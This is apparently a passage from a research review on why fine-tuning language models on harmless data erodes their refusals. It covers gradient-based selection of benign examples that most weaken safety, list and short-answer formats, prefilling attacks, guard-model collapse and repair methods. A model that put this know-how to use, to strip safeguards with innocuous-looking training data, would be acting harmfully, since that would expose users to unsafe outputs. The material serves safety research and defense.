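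They also trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, followed by 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. Safety initially dropped more steeply in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training. This supports the idea that a model can quickly lose a thin layer of alignment. But unsafe answers directly train a model not to refuse, so the experiment doesn't show that harmless data would have the same effect.

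Benignly fine-tuned models also don't behave much like models that have simply returned to pre-training. A model with only pre-training tends to continue a request as if it were part of a longer text. After training on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the request about robbing a bank with a numbered plan, as a helpful assistant would. It still followed instructions, a skill developers usually teach at about the same stage as refusals. If benign fine-tuning restores an earlier state, that state looks more like a helpful assistant without refusals than a base model. Alpaca's helpful answers would reinforce the instruction-following part of the earlier training.

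A model's old behaviour can return even if fine-tuning doesn't reverse the weight change that replaced it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers built a new behaviour into a model by editing its weights along a chosen direction, then fine-tuned the model. The behaviour partly reverted, but the edit survived. Fine-tuning changed the weights along the edited direction more than along random ones, but these changes were nearly perpendicular to the change that would have undone the edit, with a mean cosine of 0.071. Other changes must therefore have brought the old behaviour back. This corresponds to c rising while r stays the same in the r − c example.

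Safety training may itself override the base model's behaviour rather than erase it. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning?* found that three safety-training methods, tested on synthetic data, only minimally change the weights in a model's feed-forward blocks. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, took activations from a base model and put them into a middle layer of its aligned version while both processed the same prompt. The aligned model still produced fluent text, but it refused less often and behaved more like the base model. Its later layers could still use the base model's activations, so alignment had not replaced the base model's computation with an incompatible one.

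### The routing account and its curvature evidence

Guo and colleagues apply a similar idea to harmless fine-tuning. In their view, pre-training teaches a model to represent harmful content, and alignment teaches it to route those representations to a refusal. Harmless fine-tuning disrupts this routing near the output but leaves the representations intact.

They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further safety training on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, which lowered its ASR from 6.2% to 0%. Training all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the ASR to 59.6%. To see what had changed, they estimated the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix for each weight matrix at each stage.

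The further safety training made these eigenvalues about a hundred times smaller in most layers. Guo and colleagues conclude that alignment flattens the safety landscape. The model they started with appears to be the instruct version, which already refused most harmful requests, so this result is mainly about additional refusal training. The 100 Alpaca examples reduced the eigenvalues further in the middle layers, but in the last layer they made the largest eigenvalue of the down-projection 11.2 times as large. The down-projection is the matrix that writes a feed-forward block's result back into the activations passing through the model. In a similar test with science questions in place of refusals, the increase was only 1.2-fold.

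These numbers are hard to interpret because of how the team estimated curvature. Their theory uses a Fisher matrix that averages over answers the model itself would give, but they measured an "empirical" Fisher matrix, computed from fixed refusals for 100 prompts from the safety-training set. As a model learns those refusals, its gradients on them shrink, and so does the empirical Fisher matrix.

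The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a model that either refuses or complies. If it refuses with probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to the log-odds is 1 − p. The empirical Fisher value is therefore (1 − p)², while the true value is p(1 − p):

| Refusal probability p | Empirical Fisher | True Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
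| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.000999 |

If the log-odds depend on the weights exactly as before, raising p from 90% to 99% cuts the empirical value a hundredfold but the true value only about ninefold. Much of the measured flattening could therefore come from the model learning its training refusals well, without its weights becoming any safer to move.

The later increase has a similar problem, because gradients on refusals grow as refusals become less likely. In the two-option model, an 11.2-fold rise requires 1 − p to grow by a factor of only 3.3, for example when p falls from 99% to 96.7%. The science control started from a separate model trained on science questions. Its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% after the same 100 Alpaca examples. This drop is much smaller than the loss of refusals, so one would expect a smaller rise in the eigenvalue.

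A poorer fit can't be the full explanation, though, because making refusals less likely should have raised the eigenvalues in every layer, and they fell in the middle ones. This is evidence that the last layers changed differently from the middle ones. Measuring the Fisher matrix with answers sampled from each model would show how much of the contrast remains.

### Signals that survive inside the model

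Guo and colleagues also looked for the refusal signal in the activations, using the logit lens. This technique converts the activations after a given layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. At the point where the answer begins, they compared the highest score in a fixed list of refusal tokens with the highest in a list of compliance tokens.

In the aligned model, the refusal score was higher than the compliance score by the final layer. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. This is the most direct evidence that fine-tuning raised c and left much of r in place.

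A rising refusal score isn't conclusive on its own, because adding the same number to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The refusal score has to be compared with the scores of other tokens. It would also help to run the same test on harmless requests, because if the refusal score rose just as much for a question about cooking, the surviving signal would have little to do with harm.

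Cao and colleagues found that after benign fine-tuning, a linear classifier can still separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a signal of harmfulness persists in the activations even while an aligned model is writing a harmful answer. Partway through an answer, the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content more clearly as the answer went on.

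These results make it unlikely that fine-tuned chat models comply because they no longer recognise harm. They are weaker evidence about what remains of safety training. If the ability to recognise harm comes from pre-training, a classifier would find it whether fine-tuning had erased the link between recognising harm and refusing or only outweighed it. A classifier can also pick up information that the model doesn't use when it chooses an answer.

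### What a patch can prove

To test the role of each layer, Guo and colleagues ran the aligned and fine-tuned models on the same harmful prompts and copied activations from one to the other, a technique called activation patching. They measured the refusal margin m, the best refusal score minus the best compliance score. The effect of patching after layer ℓ is

(m_patched − m_fine-tuned) / (m_aligned − m_fine-tuned),

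which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the whole margin.

Patching after the last layer restored 96.9% of the margin. The opposite patch, from the fine-tuned model into the aligned one, made the aligned model's margin negative. The team concludes that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the lost refusals.

But only a final normalisation and the conversion to token scores come after the last layer. The activations there almost fully determine the answer, so copying them restores the aligned model's answer whichever layers fine-tuning damaged. If fine-tuning had changed only the first layer, this patch would have restored 100%. The missing 3.1% probably comes from small changes to the final normalisation and conversion.

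Patches at earlier layers are more informative. Their effect grew with depth, which fits the view that late layers matter. If all the damage came from the first layer and affected only the patched position, a patch right after that layer would have restored everything. However, the team patched only the position where the answer begins, so later layers could still draw on the fine-tuned model's activations for earlier prompt tokens. A weak effect from an early patch therefore doesn't rule out damage in an early layer.

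Sharma and Trivedi's method avoids this problem because it replaces the activations at every position. This is the same as running the first layers of one model followed by the remaining layers of the other. But they warn that a patch which reverses a behaviour doesn't locate its cause. The relevant change may lie in the layers that the patch replaces, or the later layers may be unable to overcome the activations they receive.

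A clearer test of the routing account would be to copy layers from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. If copying the last few layers restored refusals and copying the earlier layers did not, that would be strong evidence that the damage is near the output. Copying the fine-tuned model's last few layers into the aligned model should then make it comply with harmful requests.

### The first few tokens

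Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. This is one reason a small change could remove so many refusals. An answer that starts with "I'm sorry" will usually continue as a refusal whether or not safety training changed the later probabilities. But once the model has begun to answer the request, little in the later probabilities stops it from finishing.

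Suppose a model starts with a refusal 99% of the time and always carries it through. When it starts by complying, it breaks off and refuses in 10% of cases. Its overall refusal rate is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1, or 99.1%. If fine-tuning lowers the share of refusing openings to 30%, the overall rate falls to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%. If deeper alignment made the model break off and refuse after 80% of compliant openings, the same drop in refusing openings would leave an overall rate of 86%.

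Alpaca's answers usually begin directly with the requested content, so training on them can make such openings more likely after any request. This fits the logit-lens result of Guo and colleagues, which measures the choice of the first token. The result could therefore look like a failure of routing even if the model had learned only a new way to begin its answers.

Qi, Panda and colleagues propose two remedies, which are extending safety training beyond the opening of an answer and constraining changes to the initial tokens during fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests a version of the first, in which the order of the training examples matters. Averaged across models, this method suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. The models also resisted prefilling attacks better, in which an attacker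 writes the first words of the answer. In the example above, this would raise the 10% figure. The method should also help against benign fine-tuning, as long as that fine-tuning mainly changes the openings and leaves the later suppression intact.

Guo and colleagues started each of their fine-tuned model's answers with a refusal such as "I'm sorry", which lowered its attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing its weights. They argue that such a prefix contains no safety knowledge, so the knowledge must still be in the model. But most fluent models would tend to continue an apology with a refusal, because that is how such sentences usually continue in ordinary text.

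A comparison between two of their models, one given about 10,000 extra safety examples and the other only 256, is more convincing. After the same Alpaca training, the prefix lowered the 256-example model's ASR from 85.7% to 34.9%, a reduction of 59%, compared with 96% for the model with more safety training. Some effect of the longer safety training therefore seems to have survived in more than the opening words.

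### How quickly refusals return

Guo and colleagues also restored refusals with very little training. After the damage from 100 Alpaca examples, 10 safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% in both the Llama and Qwen models. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 were enough. Most scores on general ability tests changed little. The exception was BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. When the earlier fine-tuning had changed all the weights, the two models safety-trained on 10,000 examples lost 11 and 13 points on it.

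Fast relearning suggests that a model has kept some of its earlier safety training only if a model without such training learns more slowly. The natural control would be an instruction-following model that has never had safety training, trained on the same 10 examples. Such a model can probably already recognise harm and write a polite apology, so it might need only a few examples to connect the two. If it reached 0% just as quickly, the speed of recovery would not show whether any of the earlier safety training remained.

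Ten examples might also teach a model to refuse too much. The ability tests are mostly multiple choice, so they could miss a model that had started refusing harmless questions such as how to kill a computer process. A complete recovery would restore both the low ASR and the original boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that some structure survives fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion weights and measured the loss on individual texts before and after. For harmful content, the correlations between the two sets of losses ranged from 0.85 to 0.995. For other kinds of text, including code and medical questions, they ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. The team concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the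 weight space rather than erasing it.

However, a high correlation shows only that the pattern across texts has stayed the same. If three harmful texts had losses of 8, 9 and 10 before training and 2, 3 and 4 afterwards, the correlation would be 1, even though the model would now assign all three a much higher probability. In the Llama-3 model that the team plotted, the average loss fell only from 8.54 to 8.09. But after LoRA training, Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.995 while its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.4% to 25.5%. A model can therefore refuse far less often even when its loss pattern has barely changed. Shallow alignment is one possible explanation, because the loss on a whole text can hide a change that affects only the first few tokens of an answer.

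Bach and colleagues then used the curvature of the task loss to repair the models. Their method raises the loss on harmful texts while allowing the loss on ordinary task data to rise by at most 0.1. The update is

Δθ = H_retain⁻¹ ∇L_harmful,

where H_retain is the Hessian on the task data. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the update in directions where the task loss bends sharply and leaves more movement where the task loss is flat. The team approximates this inverse within the LoRA weights and limits the size of the steps.

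An example with two weights shows why this helps. Suppose the task loss is at a minimum, with curvature 100 along one weight and 1 along the other, and the harmful-text loss has gradient (1, 1). A plain gradient step that raises the harmful-text loss by 1 is (0.5, 0.5), and it raises the task loss by 12.6. The rescaled step is about (0.01, 0.99), which raises the harmful-text loss by the same amount but the task loss by only 0.5.

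On Llama-3.1-8B, the method lowered the rate of harmful responses from 25.5% to 3.0%, close to the original 1.4%. On Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the rate from 24.7% to 1.5% and raised the VISAGE score, which measures the safety basin, from 21.1 to 56.1. So a small, targeted update can repair most of the visible damage. The results don't show that it repairs the old mechanism, because the method suppresses harmful text without identifying what used to produce refusals.

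The team's prefilling test suggests that the restored safety is shallower than the original. When they began each answer to a harmful request with four tokens that weren't part of a refusal, the ASR was 47.4% for the original Llama-3.1-8B, 78.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 63.0% after the repair. The repair recovered about half of the lost resistance, compared with over 90% on plain requests. A developer who tested the model only on plain requests would conclude that it was almost as safe as before fine-tuning.

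### When the harmful/benign boundary disappears

Benign fine-tuning may also destroy some models' ability to recognize harm. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) used a form of LoRA to fine-tune three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples. Guard models classify requests as safe or unsafe before another model sees them.

Granite Guardian, an IBM guard model with about 2 billion weights, refused 85% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards. It didn't comply with any either, and the team classed all its outputs as ambiguous. In its last layer, the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00. A similarity score that compares the arrangement of the activations before and after fine-tuning also fell from 1 to 0. No classifier could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using those activations,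 whereas Cao and colleagues found the opposite in chat models.

The other two guard models behaved differently. WildGuard's refusal rate dropped from 35% to 5%, but its activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts. The team attributes the drop to damage in how the model uses that separation, an explanation that resembles the routing account. Llama Guard 3's activations separated the prompts less clearly after training, yet its refusal rate rose from 5% to 15%.

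The refusal rates come from only 20 harmful prompts, so each prompt counts for 5 percentage points, and the team identified refusals by searching for keywords. This method suits a classifier poorly because its normal output may be a label with no refusal in it, which probably explains why the unmodified Llama Guard 3 appeared to refuse only 5% of the time. A larger test on four public benchmarks, with another model as judge, found a smaller but clearer effect for WildGuard, whose attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

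Hossain and colleagues think that guard models are fragile because they concentrate safety in a few directions. The experiment can't establish this because it compared three models that also differ in size and prior training. Granite Guardian's collapse may not be specific to safety. If every prompt produces nearly the same activations, the model can no longer distinguish inputs of any kind, which could result from unstable training. Adding a penalty on changes to safety-related activations during the same fine-tuning kept the model's refusal rate at 75%, so the collapse was avoidable.

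The result still shows that what holds for chat models may not hold for a narrow classifier. Hossain and colleagues did not try to retrain the collapsed model. To check whether any trace of the boundary was left, they could train it on a few safety examples and compare it with a copy of its base model that had never been a classifier but was trained on the same examples.

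## Which harmless examples erode safety most

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 random examples from Alpaca, and the model then complied with 13% of harmful requests. When they trained it instead on a different 100 examples from the same dataset, it complied with 71%. Both sets contained only harmless questions and answers. If developers could tell such sets apart, they could filter their data before training, so several teams have looked for a property that predicts the damage. The candidates include resemblance to harmful examples, the size of an example's gradient, resemblance to the original safety data, and language. All are hard to separate from simpler properties, such as how an answer begins or how far training moves the weights.

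### Resemblance to harmful examples

He and colleagues scored every example in Alpaca and Dolly in two ways, using the aligned model before any fine-tuning. Representation matching compares activations. It takes the activations at the last token of each answer and looks for the benign examples closest to ten harmful ones. Gradient matching compares the directions in which examples would move the weights. For an example z with gradient g(z), the score is

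score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe,

where g_harm is the average gradient for harmful answers to ten requests, and g_safe is the average gradient for safe answers to the same requests. A training step on z raises the log-probability of the harmful answers by about ηg(z) · g_harm and that of the safe answers by about ηg(z) · g_safe. The score therefore estimates how far the step would tilt the model from refusing towards complying. The team used only the first ten tokens of each answer, and rescaled the gradients so that long and short ones counted equally.

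They then trained all the weights of Llama-2 on the 100 examples with the highest or lowest scores. GPT-3.5 graded the answers to 520 AdvBench requests, and the ASR counts only those with the most harmful grade:

| Training data | ASR, Alpaca | ASR, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 closest in activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 highest gradient scores | 66.5% | 53.3% |
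| 100 lowest gradient scores | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Whole dataset, one pass | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave an attack success rate of 65.8%, about the same as the selected Alpaca examples. The ranking is less reliable at the bottom, since the lowest-scoring Dolly examples eroded safety more than random ones.

Subtracting g_safe was essential. When He and colleagues ranked examples only by similarity to harmful gradients, the highest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 46.6% and the lowest-ranked gave 53.1%. The ranking was even more backwards on Dolly, where the highest-ranked examples gave 4.9% and the lowest-ranked gave 47.9%. One likely reason is that a harmful answer and a refusal of the same request have a lot in common, so a training step can make both more likely. Subtracting g_safe cancels the part of the gradient they share.

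The type and number of harmful examples matter too. The top Alpaca set gave an ASR of about 40% when ten hate-speech requests replaced the ten about illegal activities. In a separate test, using five harmful examples instead of ten cut the top set's ASR from 54.8% to 17.1%.

Examples chosen with Llama-2 also damaged other models, though the margin over random data was smaller than on Llama-2. On Llama-3-8B, random examples gave 25.9%, and the two selected sets gave 57.0% and 43.3%. On Gemma-7B, random examples gave 34.2%, and the selected sets gave 49.3% and 48.8%. The "Alpaca Top 100" set that Springer and colleagues used came from this kind of selection.

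### Lists and sums

He and colleagues read the examples their methods picked. The top Alpaca examples chosen by activations were all lists or bullet points. Of the top 100 chosen by gradient, 45 asked for a list when the harmful examples concerned illegal activities, and 32 were maths or unit conversions when the harmful examples concerned hate speech.

The team then tested these formats directly. Training on 100 random list examples from Alpaca gave an ASR of 39.4%, and 100 random maths examples gave 56.3%. They also rewrote the answers to random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start, and kept the questions the same. This raised the ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%.

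Shallow alignment could explain this, because training a model to open its answers with "1." makes it less likely to open with "I'm sorry". Many AdvBench requests also ask for instructions or a tutorial, which suit a list, so the effect might be smaller on other kinds of harmful request.

The result for maths is less consistent across studies. In He and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on 100 random GSM8K problems gave an average ASR of 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points between runs. Cao and colleagues saw little damage from GSM8K in most newer models. Maths examples also differ in format, since an Alpaca answer to a sum is often just a number, while GSM8K answers work through the problem in steps.

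GSM8K can also help test whether gradient scores pick up anything besides format, because its answers all have roughly the same form. Fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring problems gave an ASR of 53.4%, compared with 19.4% for the 100 lowest-scoring. Both sets improved maths accuracy by a similar amount, from 18.4% to 21.0% and 19.2% respectively. Gradient direction therefore seems to carry some information besides format. Selecting examples by their activations did not work here, as the closest examples gave an ASR of 18.3% and the most distant gave 47.3%.

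Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suggest that list examples damage safety because they resemble each other. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by activations and trained Llama-2 on 100 random examples from a cluster of list questions. A later version of the paper gives a harmfulness rate of 56.3% after training on this cluster and 40.7% after training on examples chosen for their similarity to harmful ones. For the Dolly dataset, the figures were 68.7% and 52.3%.

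The later version argues that the problem is similarity within the set, whatever the format. But the Alpaca cluster consisted of lists, so either similarity or the list format could explain its effect. The rewriting test by He and colleagues has the same limitation, because turning 100 varied answers into lists also makes them more alike. A better test would use similar examples in another format, such as ordinary paragraphs.

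Similar examples could also do more damage by moving the weights further. In He and colleagues' runs, 100 examples in batches of 20 gave 25 training steps over five passes. If all 25 steps have the same length and point the same way, the weights end up 25 step lengths from where they started. If the steps point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the distance is about √25 = 5 step lengths. If the same share of each update lies in the safety-sensitive subspace, the first update would have 25 times the Fisher cost of the second. Real training falls between these extremes.

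### Large gradients and short answers

*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a scoring method that needs no harmful examples. It scores each example by g(z) · g(z), the squared length of the example's gradient, which estimates how much a gradient step on that example would lower the loss on the same example. A high score marks the example as an outlier, meaning it is unusual for the model.

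The 100 highest-scoring examples from Alpaca or Dolly made Llama-2-7b-Chat much more harmful than random ones did, but over 90% of these high-scoring examples had very short answers. Random examples with answers of fewer than four tokens had a similar effect. A model trained on one-word answers replied to a harmful request with a single word, which wasn't a refusal but gave little practical help.

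Guan and colleagues therefore adjusted the score to favour longer answers. They tested the result on the 330 policy-based requests from the 2023 experiments, with GPT-4 grading harmfulness from 1 to 5:

| Training data | Harmfulness, Alpaca | Harmfulness, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 chosen with He and colleagues' method | 3.52 | 3.40 |
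| 100 outliers, adjusted for length | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The two selection methods did about equally well. The adjusted outliers had longer answers and still eroded safety, so brevity can't be the whole explanation. General damage to the model can't fully explain it either, because random Alpaca examples left the model safe even though they lowered a score for general answer quality from 5.40 to 3.61, and the outliers lowered it only to 3.85.

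*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* uses gradient size to protect models, by leaving out the examples with the largest gradients. In its first experiment, the team trained two models on 3,000 of Dolly's 15,000 examples, chosen in three ways. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers to AdvBench:

| Model | Before training | Largest gradients | Random | Closest to the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
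| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

The team then trained three models with LoRA on four tasks in a row: Dolly, GSM8K, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. The next table gives the ASR averaged over the four stages.

| Model | All data | Random sample | Medium gradients | Smallest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
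| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

The random sample is the fairer comparison, because training on all the data involves many more examples. Training on examples with medium gradients still gave a much lower ASR than training on the random sample. Average task performance was about the same as with random data on Llama-3.1 and better on the two Qwen models. Examples with the smallest gradients were the safest, but task performance was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with medium ones.

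The order of the tasks also affected how much safety eroded. With random data, Llama-3.1's average ASR was 31.9% in the original order, but 7.8% and 15.5% in two other orders. Selecting examples with medium gradients reduced the latter two to 1.0% and 0.8%, so selection helped in every order tested.

An audit of 10,000 Dolly examples helps to explain what gradient size measures:

| Group | Average gradient length | Loss per token | Average answer length |
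|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gradients | 1.35 | 1.67 | 201.7 tokens |
| Medium gradients | 3.89 | 2.33 | 54.6 tokens |
| Largest gradients | 16.77 | 5.23 | 11.5 tokens |

The team describes the examples with the largest gradients as format mismatches. Many are classification tasks or factual questions with short answers, which the aligned model would answer at length.

A rough calculation supports this. The loss is averaged over an answer's tokens, and if the tokens' gradients point in unrelated directions, the length of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens. Shorter answers should therefore make the largest group's gradients √(54.6/11.5) ≈ 2.2 times as long as the medium group's. If gradients also grow in proportion to the loss, that adds another factor of 2.2, for a predicted ratio of 4.9. The actual ratio is 4.3. Between the smallest and medium groups, the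 predicted ratio is 2.7 and the actual ratio is 2.9. In this dataset, gradient size mostly reflects how short an answer is and how poorly the model predicts it.

The team also argues that the examples themselves matter, not just the size of the steps they cause. As evidence, it reports that gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, lowered Qwen2.5's ASR only from 36.7% to 31.2% at the best setting. But clipping is a weak test with a version of Adam, because Adam's rescaling of each step largely cancels any shrinking that affects every gradient equally.

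Large-gradient examples may also pull a model back towards its behaviour before alignment. Llama-3.1 was closer to the pre-trained model after training on them (KL divergence of 0.51) than after training on medium-gradient examples (0.68). However, large gradients pointed towards the pre-trained weights only slightly more than medium ones did. For one matrix in Qwen2.5's last layer, the cosine was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium ones, and there was no difference in the middle layers.

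### Resemblance to the original safety data

Hsiung and colleagues also tested whether safety training lasts longer when its examples are unlike the later task. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the team built its own aligned models by training the base versions of Llama-2 on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 safe answers to harmful requests. The safe answers came from a pool of 7,774 and were either those with activations most similar to the task data's, those with the least similar, or a random sample. The team then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on the SAMSum dialogue summaries.

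The harmfulness rates after fine-tuning were:

| Model and number of safety examples | Task | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| 7B, 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, 1,000 | SAMSum | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |
| 7B, 5,000 | SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13B, 1,000 | Alpaca | 56.0% | 59.3% | 50.3% |
| 13B, 5,000 | Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
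| 13B, 1,000 | SAMSum | 85.7% | 80.0% | 77.0% |
| 13B, 5,000 | SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

In all eight comparisons, the least similar safety data gave a lower rate than the most similar, by about 6 points on average. That consistency is some evidence for the idea. But if the idea is right, random safety data should fall in between, and in three of the four Alpaca comparisons it did worse than the most similar data.

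The largest gap, 10.3 points, also partly predates the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the 13B models with 5,000 safety examples had average harmfulness rates of 16.7% for the most similar data and 10.3% for the least similar. So more than half of the gap may have come from differences in how well the safety training worked.

The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the task. After training on Alpaca, the 7B model had a harmfulness rate of 55.3% with no safety examples and 32.3% with all 7,774. The paper proposes that fine-tuning services compare a customer's data with the safety data of several models and pick the model with the least overlap. An average gap of 6 points gives only modest support for this proposal.

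### Language

The same harmless content can have different effects in different languages. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless examples in English with the help of a language model and translated them into eight other languages. They used LoRA to fine-tune six models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, then tested them on 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of the training data.

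For three of the models, compliance with the English requests changed as follows:

| Model | Before training | English data | Portuguese data | Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The fall in Qwen3-0.6B may only mean that the model was getting worse, because it also complied with fewer harmless requests. The ranking of languages also changes with the LoRA scaling factor, which controls how strongly the added weights affect the model. With a smaller factor, Gemma-3-1B complied with 44.1% of requests after training in English, 36.8% after Portuguese and 44.8% after Hindi.

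The amount of text available in a language also doesn't reliably predict the damage. It correlated with the change in compliance in two of the smallest models when requests were in the training language, but not significantly in the other four models, or in any model when requests were in English. Irish had little text online and also the worst translations, 17% of which native speakers judged inaccurate.

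The language used to test a model's safety may matter more than the language of its training data. Gemma-3-4B showed almost no change on harmful English requests after training in English, but Portuguese training made it comply with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) found a similar difference between languages in Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights. After LoRA training on harmless English, Korean and Chinese instructions, an automatic judge flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%. The change in English was under one percentage point. The Korean figure was still about 18% when the team left out the Korean training data.

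The automatic judge exaggerated the damage. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from one run without knowing which model had written them. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the judge's 14.1. The judge also flagged 5.5 points more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless requests. Hawkins and colleagues translated non-English answers back into English for an automatic judge, so similar errors could explain some of the differences between languages in their results.

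### A test with low-conflict data

If certain examples cause the damage, training only on the others should prevent it. Guo and colleagues tested this on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the standard Instruct model and two with further safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They trained all the weights on the 100 Alpaca examples that scored lowest under each of two rankings, one following He and colleagues and the other following Guan and colleagues.

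| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Random | Least similar to harmful gradients | Lowest outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 added safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 added safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Selection lowered the ASR by 9 to 29 points in five of the six comparisons, but the ASR never fell below 52%. In the sixth, the ASR was higher with selected data than with random data (70.6% against 63.4%). This difference may be noise, since each figure averages only two runs and the paper elsewhere gives 59.6% for random data in the same setting.

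Guo and colleagues conclude in their introduction that the results rule out gradient conflict as the main cause. In their discussion, they more carefully treat conflict as a factor in how severe the damage is. The experiment supports the more careful claim, but only to a limited extent because, as the team describes it, the first ranking compares examples only with harmful gradients and doesn't subtract similarity to refusals. The same method failed for He and colleagues, whose lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 53.1%, very close to the 52.7% to 54.6% in Guo and colleagues' experiment. When He and colleagues did subtract similarity to refusals, the lowest-ranked examples gave only 3.8%.

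The second ranking depends on the size of an example's gradient and the length of its answer, so it doesn't measure conflict. Some of the "low-conflict" examples may therefore have conflicted with refusals. Repeating the experiment with the full score would show whether better selection can protect Llama-3.1.

### Why random data gave such different results

Random Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 13.0% in one study and 76.2% in the other. The two set-ups compare as follows:

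| | He and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Training data | 100 random Alpaca examples | 100 random Alpaca examples |
| Weights trained | All | All |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Passes and batch size | 5 passes, batches of 20 | 5 passes, batches of 20 |
| Test requests | 520 from AdvBench | 330 policy-based requests |
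| Judge | GPT-3.5, top grade only | GPT-4o mini, unsafe or not |
| Runs | 5 | 2 |

The learning rate, number of passes and batch size were the same, so they can't explain the gap. The test requests alone can't explain it either, because Guan and colleagues tested Llama-2 with the policy-based requests and found it just as safe after training on random examples as before.

The model is a more likely explanation. In He and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on random data gave 25.9% on Llama-3-8B, twice the figure for Llama-2. The remaining 50-point gap between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 could come from differences in the models, the test requests, the judge or some combination.

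The judge could account for much of it. After training on openly harmful examples, 95.3% of Llama-2's answers contained no refusal phrase, but only 65.8% got the top grade for harmfulness. A strict standard can therefore exclude many answers that another judge would rate unsafe. But it can't have excluded many of Llama-2's answers after training on random examples, because only 18.7% of them lacked a refusal phrase.

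The same learning rate may also disturb Llama-3.1 more than the older Llama-2. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, 100 random examples cut Llama-3.1's accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 68.6% to about 55%. Llama-2 also lost general quality in Guan and colleagues' tests, but it still refused harmful requests. The most likely explanation is that Llama-2's refusals were unusually hard to remove with random data, and that a looser standard for harm widened the gap. Testing both models with the same requests and judge would show how much each factor contributed.

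### Format, direction and distance

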